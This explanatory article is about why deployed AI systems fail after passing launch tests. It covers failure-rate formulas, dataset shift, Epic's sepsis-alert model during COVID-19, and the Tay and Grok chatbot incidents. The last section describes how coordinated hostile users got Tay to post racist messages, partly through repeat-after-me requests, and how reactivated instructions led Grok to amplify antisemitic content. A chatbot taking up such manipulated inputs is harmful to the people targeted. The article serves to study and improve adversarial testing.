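# Adversarial testing of deployed AI systems over time: why failures appear after launch

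## Why a system that passed its launch tests can fail later

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail so that its makers can repair the weakness before it hurts someone. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is usually called red teaming, and people or programs can do it. Developers commonly test AI systems before release. Testing over time continues for as long as people use the system, because it can pass every launch test and still fail months later. By then, its users may want different things from it, attackers have had time to study it, and its developers have probably changed some of the software.

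In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the case for measuring AI systems after launch. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), gives two reasons why launch tests fall short. Most of them take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use, and an AI system can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. The report draws on three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and a review of 87 papers, so it is a good record of what practitioners worry about. It contains no measured rate of late failures, and readers need older work on software reliability to understand how those failures happen.

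### Failure conditions, latent and new

A deployed system consists of a model, which is trained to turn inputs into outputs, and the instructions, data sources, tools, filters and serving software around it. The model can be a small part of the whole. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which carries data in and out. They were writing at Google before chatbots were a mass product, but a chatbot with a search tool and a safety filter is built in much the same way. If a tester queries the model without the filter and standing instructions, the results are for a different system from the one the public will use.

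Users and attackers are outside this boundary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places them in the system's environment, along with administrators, outside service providers and infrastructure. The environment matters to testing because it determines which parts of the system run, and how often.

A failure condition is a combination of input, state and configuration under which the system breaks a stated requirement. State covers whatever has built up before the input arrives, such as earlier turns of a conversation or a document the system has just fetched. Configuration covers the version, the settings and the tools that are switched on. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failing when it departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Chatbots are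 prone to the second kind of failure because nobody can list in advance everything a good answer must avoid.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) advises against speaking of a "fault" or "bug" inside even an ordinary program. Many different repairs can remove the same failures, so the fault has no unique location, whereas anyone can observe whether the program broke its specification on a given input. The advice applies even more to neural networks, because their failures can seldom be traced to a line of code.

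A latent failure condition is present at launch, but neither the tests nor early use happened to encounter it. It shows up later, when someone enters an input that triggers it. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until something activates it. A new failure condition comes from a change made after launch, such as a retrained model, an edited instruction or a different data feed. Avižienis and colleagues treat every modification during use as part of development, and an edit in month nine can introduce mistakes just as the original build could.

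More launch tests, or better chosen ones, might have caught a latent condition, but no launch test could have caught one that arose after launch. A developer who has kept the launch version can tell the two apart by running the failing input on it many times, in the same state. Repeated runs are needed because, if the system's outputs vary, a single good answer is weak evidence that the failure is new.

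### The failure rate as a sum

The chance that a system fails in use depends on what people ask of it and on how well it copes with each kind of request. Let x stand for a type of input, with a whole conversation counting as one input. Let p_t(x) be the share of use at time t that type x makes up, and q_t(x) the chance that the system fails on an input of that type. The overall failure rate is then

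R_t = Σ p_t(x)·q_t(x)

where the sum runs over all types. Frankl and colleagues give the same formula in a simpler form. They take each possible input's share of use, which they call the operational profile, and multiply it by 1 if the program fails on that input and by 0 if it does not. An AI system needs a probability in place of the 1 or 0, because its outputs vary. The subscript t is there because both quantities can move.

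Suppose short chats make up 99% of use and fail 0.01% of the time, while long chats make up 1% and fail 2% of the time. These figures are invented, but ChatGPT has been less reliable in long conversations. The table shows R for launch day and three later situations.

| Situation | Short chats (share × failure chance) | Long chats (share × failure chance) | R | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
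| Launch | 99% × 0.01% | 1% × 2% | about 0.03% | 299 |
| Long chats become popular | 90% × 0.01% | 10% × 2% | about 0.21% | 2,090 |
| An update harms short chats | 99% × 0.19% | 1% × 2% | about 0.21% | 2,081 |
| An attacker sends only long chats | 0% | 100% × 2% | 2% | 20,000 |

If a system fails much more often in long chats than in short ones, its overall failure rate can rise sevenfold when long chats grow from 1% to 10% of use, even though nobody has changed the system. An update that makes short chats fail 19 times as often can raise the overall rate by almost the same amount. Somebody who watches only the overall rate cannot tell a change in the users from a change in the software, and the two need different remedies. Rolling back to the old version would undo the bad update but would not fix the long chats, because that weakness was already there at launch.

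Often both move at once. The change in R between an earlier time t and a later time s then splits into two sums:

R_s − R_t = Σ [p_s(x) − p_t(x)]·q_t(x) + Σ p_s(x)·[q_s(x) − q_t(x)]

The left-hand sum is the part due to changed use, calculated with the old failure chances. The right-hand sum is the part due to changed failure chances, weighted by the new pattern of use. An update therefore does the most damage when it weakens the system on a kind of request that is becoming more common.

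An attacker changes p more deliberately. Ordinary users send whatever they need that day, but an attacker looks for the x with the highest q and sends that, so the average over all users hardly matters. Long chats fail 2% of the time on average, for example, but some narrow kind of long chat may fail half the time. Persistence also helps. If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, a hundred tries have an 87% chance of producing at least one. An adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how a defence responds, should do better than that.

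*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) examines how much a change in use can affect a reliability estimate. Bishop imagines a program with a block of code that always runs and two equally long branches. Testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but live use divides evenly between them. The upper limit that testing had placed on the program's probability of failure rises about 17 times, although the code is unchanged. If the tests are divided evenly and live use is split 99 to 1, the limit does not rise. This is a decent argument for giving rare kinds of use a larger share of the tests than they are expected to have in live use.

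The factor of 17 should not be applied to AI systems. Bishop assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every line and that failures rise in proportion to how often the code runs, an assumption he describes as open to challenge. A neural network also has no separate branch for each type of request. Bishop presents field data from a commercial telephone-controlled switch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of usage. He suggests that the move from field trials to full operation may have caused the drop.

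### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, drawn from the same mix of inputs that users will send, and sees no failures. The system may still fail at a low rate. If the true failure rate is R, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − R)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for R gives roughly 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such test rounds. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, valid for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

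At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures daily. The clean test cannot rule out that many failures, though it does not show that they will happen. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million clean tests. Frankl and colleagues similarly point out that demonstrating that software hardly ever fails takes an infeasible amount of testing under realistic use.

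The bound also applies to the average failure rate, so it provides very little information about rare types of input. In the chat example, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests would be long chats. If each long chat had a 2% chance of failing, there would be a 55% chance that all 30 passed. Even with 30 clean results, the true failure rate on long chats could be nearly 10%. If long chats then grew to a tenth of use, they alone could raise R to almost 1%, about ten times the bound, and this would still be consistent with the launch results.

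Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use handle billions a day. A query that drew a harmless answer in the test may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one. They therefore measure that chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability, instead of recording a pass or a fail. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

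Jones and colleagues' method makes real progress on the problem of scale but does not address the problem of time. They assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution and, in the misuse tests, that adversaries do not adapt. They note in a footnote that data from a beta test can narrow the gap between test and live use but do not handle changes over time. In terms of the formula, their method extrapolates to many more draws from the same p, with the same q.

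The bound from 3,000 tests does not hold against an attacker because it limits only the average failure rate. An average of 0.1% is compatible with a type of input that makes up 0.1% of use and fails every time, and an attacker needs to find only that type. The bound also does not carry over to later versions of the system, because the 3,000 results measured the version that ran that day and an updated version has its own failure rate q. The developer may have good reasons to think the update is harmless, but confidence in the new version then rests on those reasons rather than on the old tests.

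Red teaming cannot fill the gap by itself, because it does not estimate how often the system will fail in use. Frankl and colleagues distinguish operational testing, which samples inputs as users would send them, from debug testing, which, like red teaming, selects inputs likely to cause failures. The share of debug tests that fail has no necessary relation to the share of uses that will fail. Debug testing can still improve the system. Suppose all of a program's failures come from one region of inputs, which makes up a share f of use, and a single repair would remove them all. If each debug test hits the region with probability d, the expected chance of failure in use after T tests is f(1 − d)^T. With operational tests, it is f(1 − f)^T. Debug testing therefore leaves a lower expected chance of failure whenever d is larger than f, which means the testers' choices hit the region more often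 than random samples of use would.

Hunting for failures is the only method with much chance of finding very rare ones. But when a system has several failure regions, testers may find many failures that almost no user would ever meet and miss a common one. For AI systems, two further points favour hunting. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how much harm each failure does, and an adversary can cause frequent failures in a region that ordinary users never reach.

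### Three kinds of shift

Input drift is a change over time in the kinds of input a system receives, or in how common each kind is. Machine-learning researchers use more specific terms, which they define using X (the information the system receives) and Y (the correct answer). *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint probability of X and Y. Three special cases are common.

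In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A lender that starts advertising to students will see younger applicants with less credit history, but a person with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before. In prevalence shift, some answers become more or less common, but the kinds of input that go with each answer stay the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu in January, but the symptoms of flu don't change. Researchers also call this prior probability shift, label shift or target shift (*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, 2023). In concept drift, the relationship between input and answer changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) mentions a sudden turn in the economy, after which people with the same income and debts have a different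 chance of default.

Types of dataset shift can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can count as both covariate shift and prevalence shift unless the definitions include a condition that separates them.

Of the three, covariate shift changes p but not q, provided the types x are narrow enough. The other two can raise q even when the software stays the same, so a rise in q does not prove that somebody changed it. Under concept drift, the right answer changes, and a system that keeps giving the old one starts to fail. Prevalence shift can also make a system's usual answer wrong more often. Suppose a certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it. When 5% of all patients have flu, about 30% of those with the symptoms have it. When 30% of all patients have flu, the figure is about 77%. A program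 that answers "not flu" to these symptoms would therefore go from being wrong about 30% of the time to being wrong about 77% of the time.

A shift in the inputs doesn't prove that a system has failed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a shopping site with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an alert goes off. A marketing campaign may have drawn in older shoppers, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or an unannounced change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case the problem is in the data supply rather than the model. The alert looks identical in all three cases, so the engineer needs information from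 outside the model, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to tell them apart.

### Why one change can alter everything

Engineers try to divide conventional software into parts with firm boundaries, so that they can change one part and retest mainly that part. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning erodes these boundaries. A model combines many input signals into one result, and how much it relies on each signal depends on all the others. If the values of one signal change, the importance of every other signal may change too. Adding or removing a signal may have the same effect, as may changing a learning setting or how data is selected. They call this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

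Improving one part of a system can also cause a failure. Suppose a data feed reports values 10% too high, and a model has learned to compensate. If the team that owns the feed corrects the error without telling anyone, the model will still compensate for it, and its output will be wrong. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar effect in systems where several models vote. Making one model more accurate can make the group less accurate if that model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

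The principle comes from engineering experience, and its "everything" is not a measured result. Many changes surely leave most behaviour as it was, but engineers cannot tell beforehand which ones will. For example, an instruction added to make a chatbot's answers shorter applies to every conversation, including one about the dose of a medicine. It can cause a regression, where a behaviour that met its requirement before a change no longer does, even in behaviour that seems unrelated to the edit. This is the reason to keep a regression suite, a stored set of tests that includes past failures, and to rerun all of it after each change. However, detecting a small rise in failures takes far more runs than detecting a large one.

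Even a full rerun of the tests leaves out changes that nobody reports. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that adopts new product numbers but keeps the old ones in the system to ease the transition. New products get only a new number, while the model still relies on the old numbers for some old products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model relied on them all along, but the deletion creates the condition for failure, and whoever deletes the code has no reason to think it will affect the model.

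## When the inputs change: hospital sepsis alerts during COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the software alerts that warned its staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and nurses reported that the alerts were going off too often, though nobody had attacked the software.

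The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. Its first version is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into an estimate of risk. The items include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. The score is not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 from the model's second version does not mean a 60% risk.

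### The spring of 2020

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the hospital switched the alerts off because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients (covariate shift) and altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis (concept drift). A fever that had once pointed to a bacterial infection might now mean COVID-19, so weights learned from earlier patients could produce misleading alerts. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, and their letter gives no count of false alerts.

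Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted all alerts, both true and false. They collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

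| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Version 1's weights are fixed, so the same record always produces the same score. The extra alerts must have come from changes in the records, either because the patients were sicker or because staff tested and documented them differently. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise because they left fewer patients on the wards. But even if none of the roughly 3,500 absent patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would make only 14%. The actual figure was 21%, with 410 more alerts a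 day than before, so the remaining patients were also scoring higher than earlier patients had.

It is much less clear that the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they cite evidence that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Many of the alerts may have identified patients in real danger. They could still do harm, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis and even a correct alert interrupts a nurse who has no time to spare. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but neither publication gives a count to support this.

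### A weak model before the pandemic

The same model had performed poorly in 2019. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

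In the validation, with the threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight people to find one case. Doctors often already knew about the cases the model caught. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two sides defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the validation study, explains that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and discarded scores from after clinicians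 had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

A later Michigan study supports him. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. If a model treats a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, much of its apparent accuracy comes from the doctor's judgment.

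This weakness was a latent failure condition that a good local test could have found. Showing that a model has lost performance requires measuring it in two periods against the same definition of sepsis. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* does this for another sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients admitted in 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than if it had performed as well as it did in 2008–2010.

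Neither the validation nor the alert count provides such a pair of measurements for Epic's model in April 2020. There is some indirect evidence that its performance fell. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, and the pandemic made the average hospital patient sicker. The size of any fall is unknown. The model already missed two in three sepsis cases in the 2019 figures, so a hospital that blamed everything on COVID-19 would be trying to restore that level of performance.

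### When an alert changes the outcome

Measuring a loss gets harder once clinicians act on the alerts, because their actions change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the model. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the work that followed. One of its examples is a forecast of light traffic, which draws drivers to the road and so turns out wrong. Another is a video that gets clicks because a website predicted people would like it and displayed it prominently.

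A sepsis alert can look wrong because staff acted on it and prevented the sepsis. Among 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 80, the hospital's records will show 60 cases, 40 of them flagged. The share of alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 20%, and the share of cases caught falls from 80% to 67%. Both would fall further if treatment prevented more of the flagged cases.

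An alert can also help create the case it predicted. Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. In practice, researchers infer the suspicion from an order for a culture and doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may be recorded as a sepsis case.

In the notation of performative prediction, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use that model. Conventional testing measures the model's average error, or risk, on fixed data. Performative risk is the error on the data that the model's own use brings about:

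PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Developers usually respond to drift by retraining. Each new model θ_{k+1} minimizes expected loss on D(θ_k), the data generated while the previous model was in use. In a hospital, this could remove useful alerts. If alerts lead to early treatment and flagged patients do well, the next model may rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them. Without early treatment, these patients would fall ill, and the model after that would flag them again.

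Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions. Let ε be the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. The error must curve upwards by at least γ as the parameters move away from their best values, and its slope must change by at most β per unit of change in the data. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining divides the distance to a stable model by at least γ/(εβ). When that factor is 2, for example, five rounds cut the distance to at most 1/32 of the original.

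A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, but a stable model is not necessarily the best available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Their basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That seems doubtful in a hospital, where staff who have had months of false alarms may respond differently from staff who are new to the software.

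*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies a similar case, in which a prediction directly affects the outcome of the person it concerns. The paper assumes that once the prediction is known, the model that produced it has no further effect on the outcome. A hospital that wants to isolate the effect of its alerts should therefore record every score its staff saw.

### Testing while the patients change

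Hospitals can avoid the feedback by running a model silently, so that it calculates scores but nobody sees them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a model moves to a new clinical setting. But a silent model helps no patients, and hospitals can't learn from the trial how staff will respond.

The quickest check on a live model is an alarm that goes off when the inputs or the number of alerts changes. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had reached 15% in the week that began 14 days after the first case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, so an alarm might have drawn attention to the change a week or so earlier. But like the shopping site's drift alert, it could not have shown the committee whether anything was wrong, or why.

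A model can also fail because the hospital's software has changed, even if its patients have not. In a supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly lost accuracy. The hospital had switched to new data-management software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Reformatting the inputs fixed the problem.

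*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much a change in inputs has harmed a model's performance before the true outcomes are known. Its running example is a music service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. When recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, which would mean more of them will leave. But the software may instead have failed to match some users to their listening history and filled in zeros, and those users would be no more likely to leave than before.

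The method works as follows:

1. Take a reference batch of older records with known outcomes, and a current batch whose outcomes are still unknown.
2. Check the data pipeline's own logs for changes, such as failed matches between tables, stale data or a new version of a calculation.
3. Reproduce those faults in the reference batch. If age has gone missing from 60% of current records, delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
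4. Reweight the reference batch to match the current population. The weight is P_E(A)/P_R(A), the frequency of characteristics A in the current batch divided by their frequency in the reference batch. Only characteristics that the faults have left intact can go into A.
5. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. The result is an estimate of how well the model is doing now.
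6. Undo one fault, keep everything else, and run the test again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The test is counterfactual because it estimates how the model would have done on the old records if they had come from today's population and passed through today's pipeline.

Leest and colleagues first show what happens when engineers guess the cause. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught.

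| What really changed | Assume nothing changed | Assume the users changed | Assume the pipeline changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline (a failed match) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A method built for the wrong cause did worse than ignoring the shift altogether. When both had changed, neither single-cause method beat doing nothing.

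They then tested the full method on twelve benchmark tasks and three datasets that ran over time, covering subscriptions, trip durations and loans. On the benchmark tasks with missing data, its estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.8 for assuming no change and 4.0 for reweighting alone. The full method usually had the smallest error, but for the F1 score on loans with missing data, its error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

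The estimates of how much each repair would help may be more useful than the estimates of current performance. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, one large fault in week 6 barely hurt the model, while a changed table of payment types did the most damage. An engineer with only drift alarms would have had little reason to start with the payment table. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

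In week 8 of the simulation, the model's performance dropped sharply as the share of departing users nearly doubled, and the method missed the drop. Leest and colleagues could not establish why. They had also injected the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified every one correctly. In another experiment with four faults at once, the estimates got worse as more of the faults went unidentified. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a live system, in a hospital or elsewhere.

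In April 2020, reweighting would have addressed only part of the problem. Engineers could have reweighted records from 2019 to resemble a hospital without planned surgery. They could also have calculated how many alerts that mix of patients should produce, and treated a large excess as a sign that something else had changed. But the 2019 records contained no COVID-19 patients, so reweighting could not have accounted for them. Reweighting also works only if the relationship between the characteristics used to weight the records and the outcome stays the same, and Finlayson and colleagues say that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis changed.

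A model can be designed to give no prediction for patients unlike any in the older records. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) built one called COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don't know”*, which marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate. This should reduce false alarms, but in a new epidemic the unfamiliar patients may include many of the sickest, and staff would have to monitor them without the software's help.

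### Version 2 and the regulator

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It replaces the single formula with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

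Version 2 is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so hospitals cannot safely copy one another's settings. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

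Staff saw version 2's alerts during the study, while version 1 ran silently, so any treatment the alerts prompted could have affected both versions' results. The overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at every site, which suggests the effect on recorded cases was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, between March and August 2024. They found no decline from week to week, though a period of less than six months without a new epidemic is not a demanding test. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that switched definitions could therefore see its model's measured performance change suddenly, even with the same patients and software. Changes in billing can have a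 similar effect. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues cite a 2.8-fold rise in recorded cases of severe sepsis almost immediately after a change in US billing rules.

Some hospitals kept using version 1 after studies criticised it. Michigan resumed using it for live alerts before moving to version 2 in November 2024. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. TechTarget reported that a Northwell Health review of studies published up to that month put the Epic Sepsis Model's average area under the curve at 0.65.

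The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review the original tool before hospitals began to use it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that no formal system tracked the tool's safety or performance across hospitals. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request places no duties on vendors or hospitals, so hospitals are still largely responsible for checking the alerts they use.

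## When hostile users supply the input: Tay and Grok

On a public social network, strangers write much of what a chatbot reads, and some of them want it to fail, whereas hospital patients do not choose their symptoms to fool the software. Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok both failed in public this way, nine years apart, though both companies said they had tested their bots beforehand.

### Tay, March 2016

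Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft wanted it to learn from the people who wrote to it. Some of them soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft deleted posts through the day and suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, so staff could hardly have checked each post before it went out.

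Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). His post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), describes filters, user studies with varied groups of people and stress tests under a range of conditions. The tests were meant to make talking to Tay pleasant. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind that occurred, which he called a coordinated attack by a subset of users.

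Coordination lets hostile users build on one another's attempts. People in a user study mostly talk to the bot separately and have no reason to share what goes wrong. When someone in a hostile group finds an input that works, everyone in the group can send it. The mix of inputs p then moves quickly towards whichever input has the highest failure chance q, even if nobody searches systematically, as more determined attackers do.

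Microsoft did not publish what the weakness was. Many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, and it is still unclear whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay learned it. Tay also denied the Holocaust in answer to a direct question, which repetition does not explain. Its filters worked on some subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014 and about whom Tay gave a safe, prepared answer, but a filter of this kind covers only the subjects that someone thought to list.

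Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. Its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, which Tay reportedly resembled, had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. But Xiaoice had different users, who wrote in a different language and on different services, so its record was weak evidence of what Twitter users would do.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. Tay got stuck repeating one message several times a second in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down again.

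### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. On the social network X, users can tag @grok in a post, and the bot reads the conversation and replies in public. Hostile posts were therefore part of its normal input long before July 2025, but according to xAI, the bot's instructions changed that month.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update took effect in code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the language model receives its input. The update added instructions that xAI had already retired. Some told the bot to be blunt even if that offended people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply engagingly, as a human would.

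By the next morning, staff saw antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The bot repeated one trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). xAI switched @grok off at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the update.

xAI says it found the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and measuring what changes. An engineer would take the posts that had drawn bad replies, run them with the full instructions, then run them again with a line missing. If the bad replies stop, that line was necessary.

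If either of two instructions is enough to cause the failure, removing them one at a time will make both appear harmless, because the failure will continue each time. xAI listed eleven added lines, so checking every combination would mean testing 2,048 versions of the instructions, each run many times. The company blamed three passages, on bluntness, tone and human-like engagement, but did not publish how many combinations it tried or how often each one failed.

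Afterwards, xAI deleted the added instructions and restructured the system. It simulated the posts and threads that had set off the failure to confirm that the bot now handled them. Developers add tests to a regression suite in the same way. xAI also said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks, and promised to publish the bot's new instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Why testing one half can miss the failure

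According to xAI, the failure required both the changed instructions and a hostile post. The table shows the four combinations. "New" here means newly active, because xAI had used the lines before and then retired them.

| | Ordinary posts | Hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Old instructions** (before 7 July) | Normal replies. Everyday use tests this. | The bot mostly resists. Red teaming before the update tests this. |
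| **New instructions** (from 7 July) | Blunter, chattier replies. A routine check after the update tests this. | The bot takes up and amplifies extremist views. Only hostile tests of the updated bot reach this. |

Tests can easily miss failures that occur only when an updated bot reads hostile posts. Suppose, hypothetically, that 0.1% of the posts a bot reads are hostile, and that the updated bot fails on 5% of those and never fails otherwise. A thousand posts sampled from normal traffic and sent to the updated bot would have about a 95% chance of producing no failures. A thousand hostile posts sent to the old version would also produce none. But a hundred hostile posts sent to the updated version would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. At a million posts a day, the updated bot would fail publicly about 50 times daily.

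Tay was exploitable from launch, and hostile users triggered the failure within hours. Grok already had hostile users when an update made it exploitable. xAI could therefore remove the added instructions and return to a version that had worked better, while Microsoft had no earlier, safer Tay to restore.

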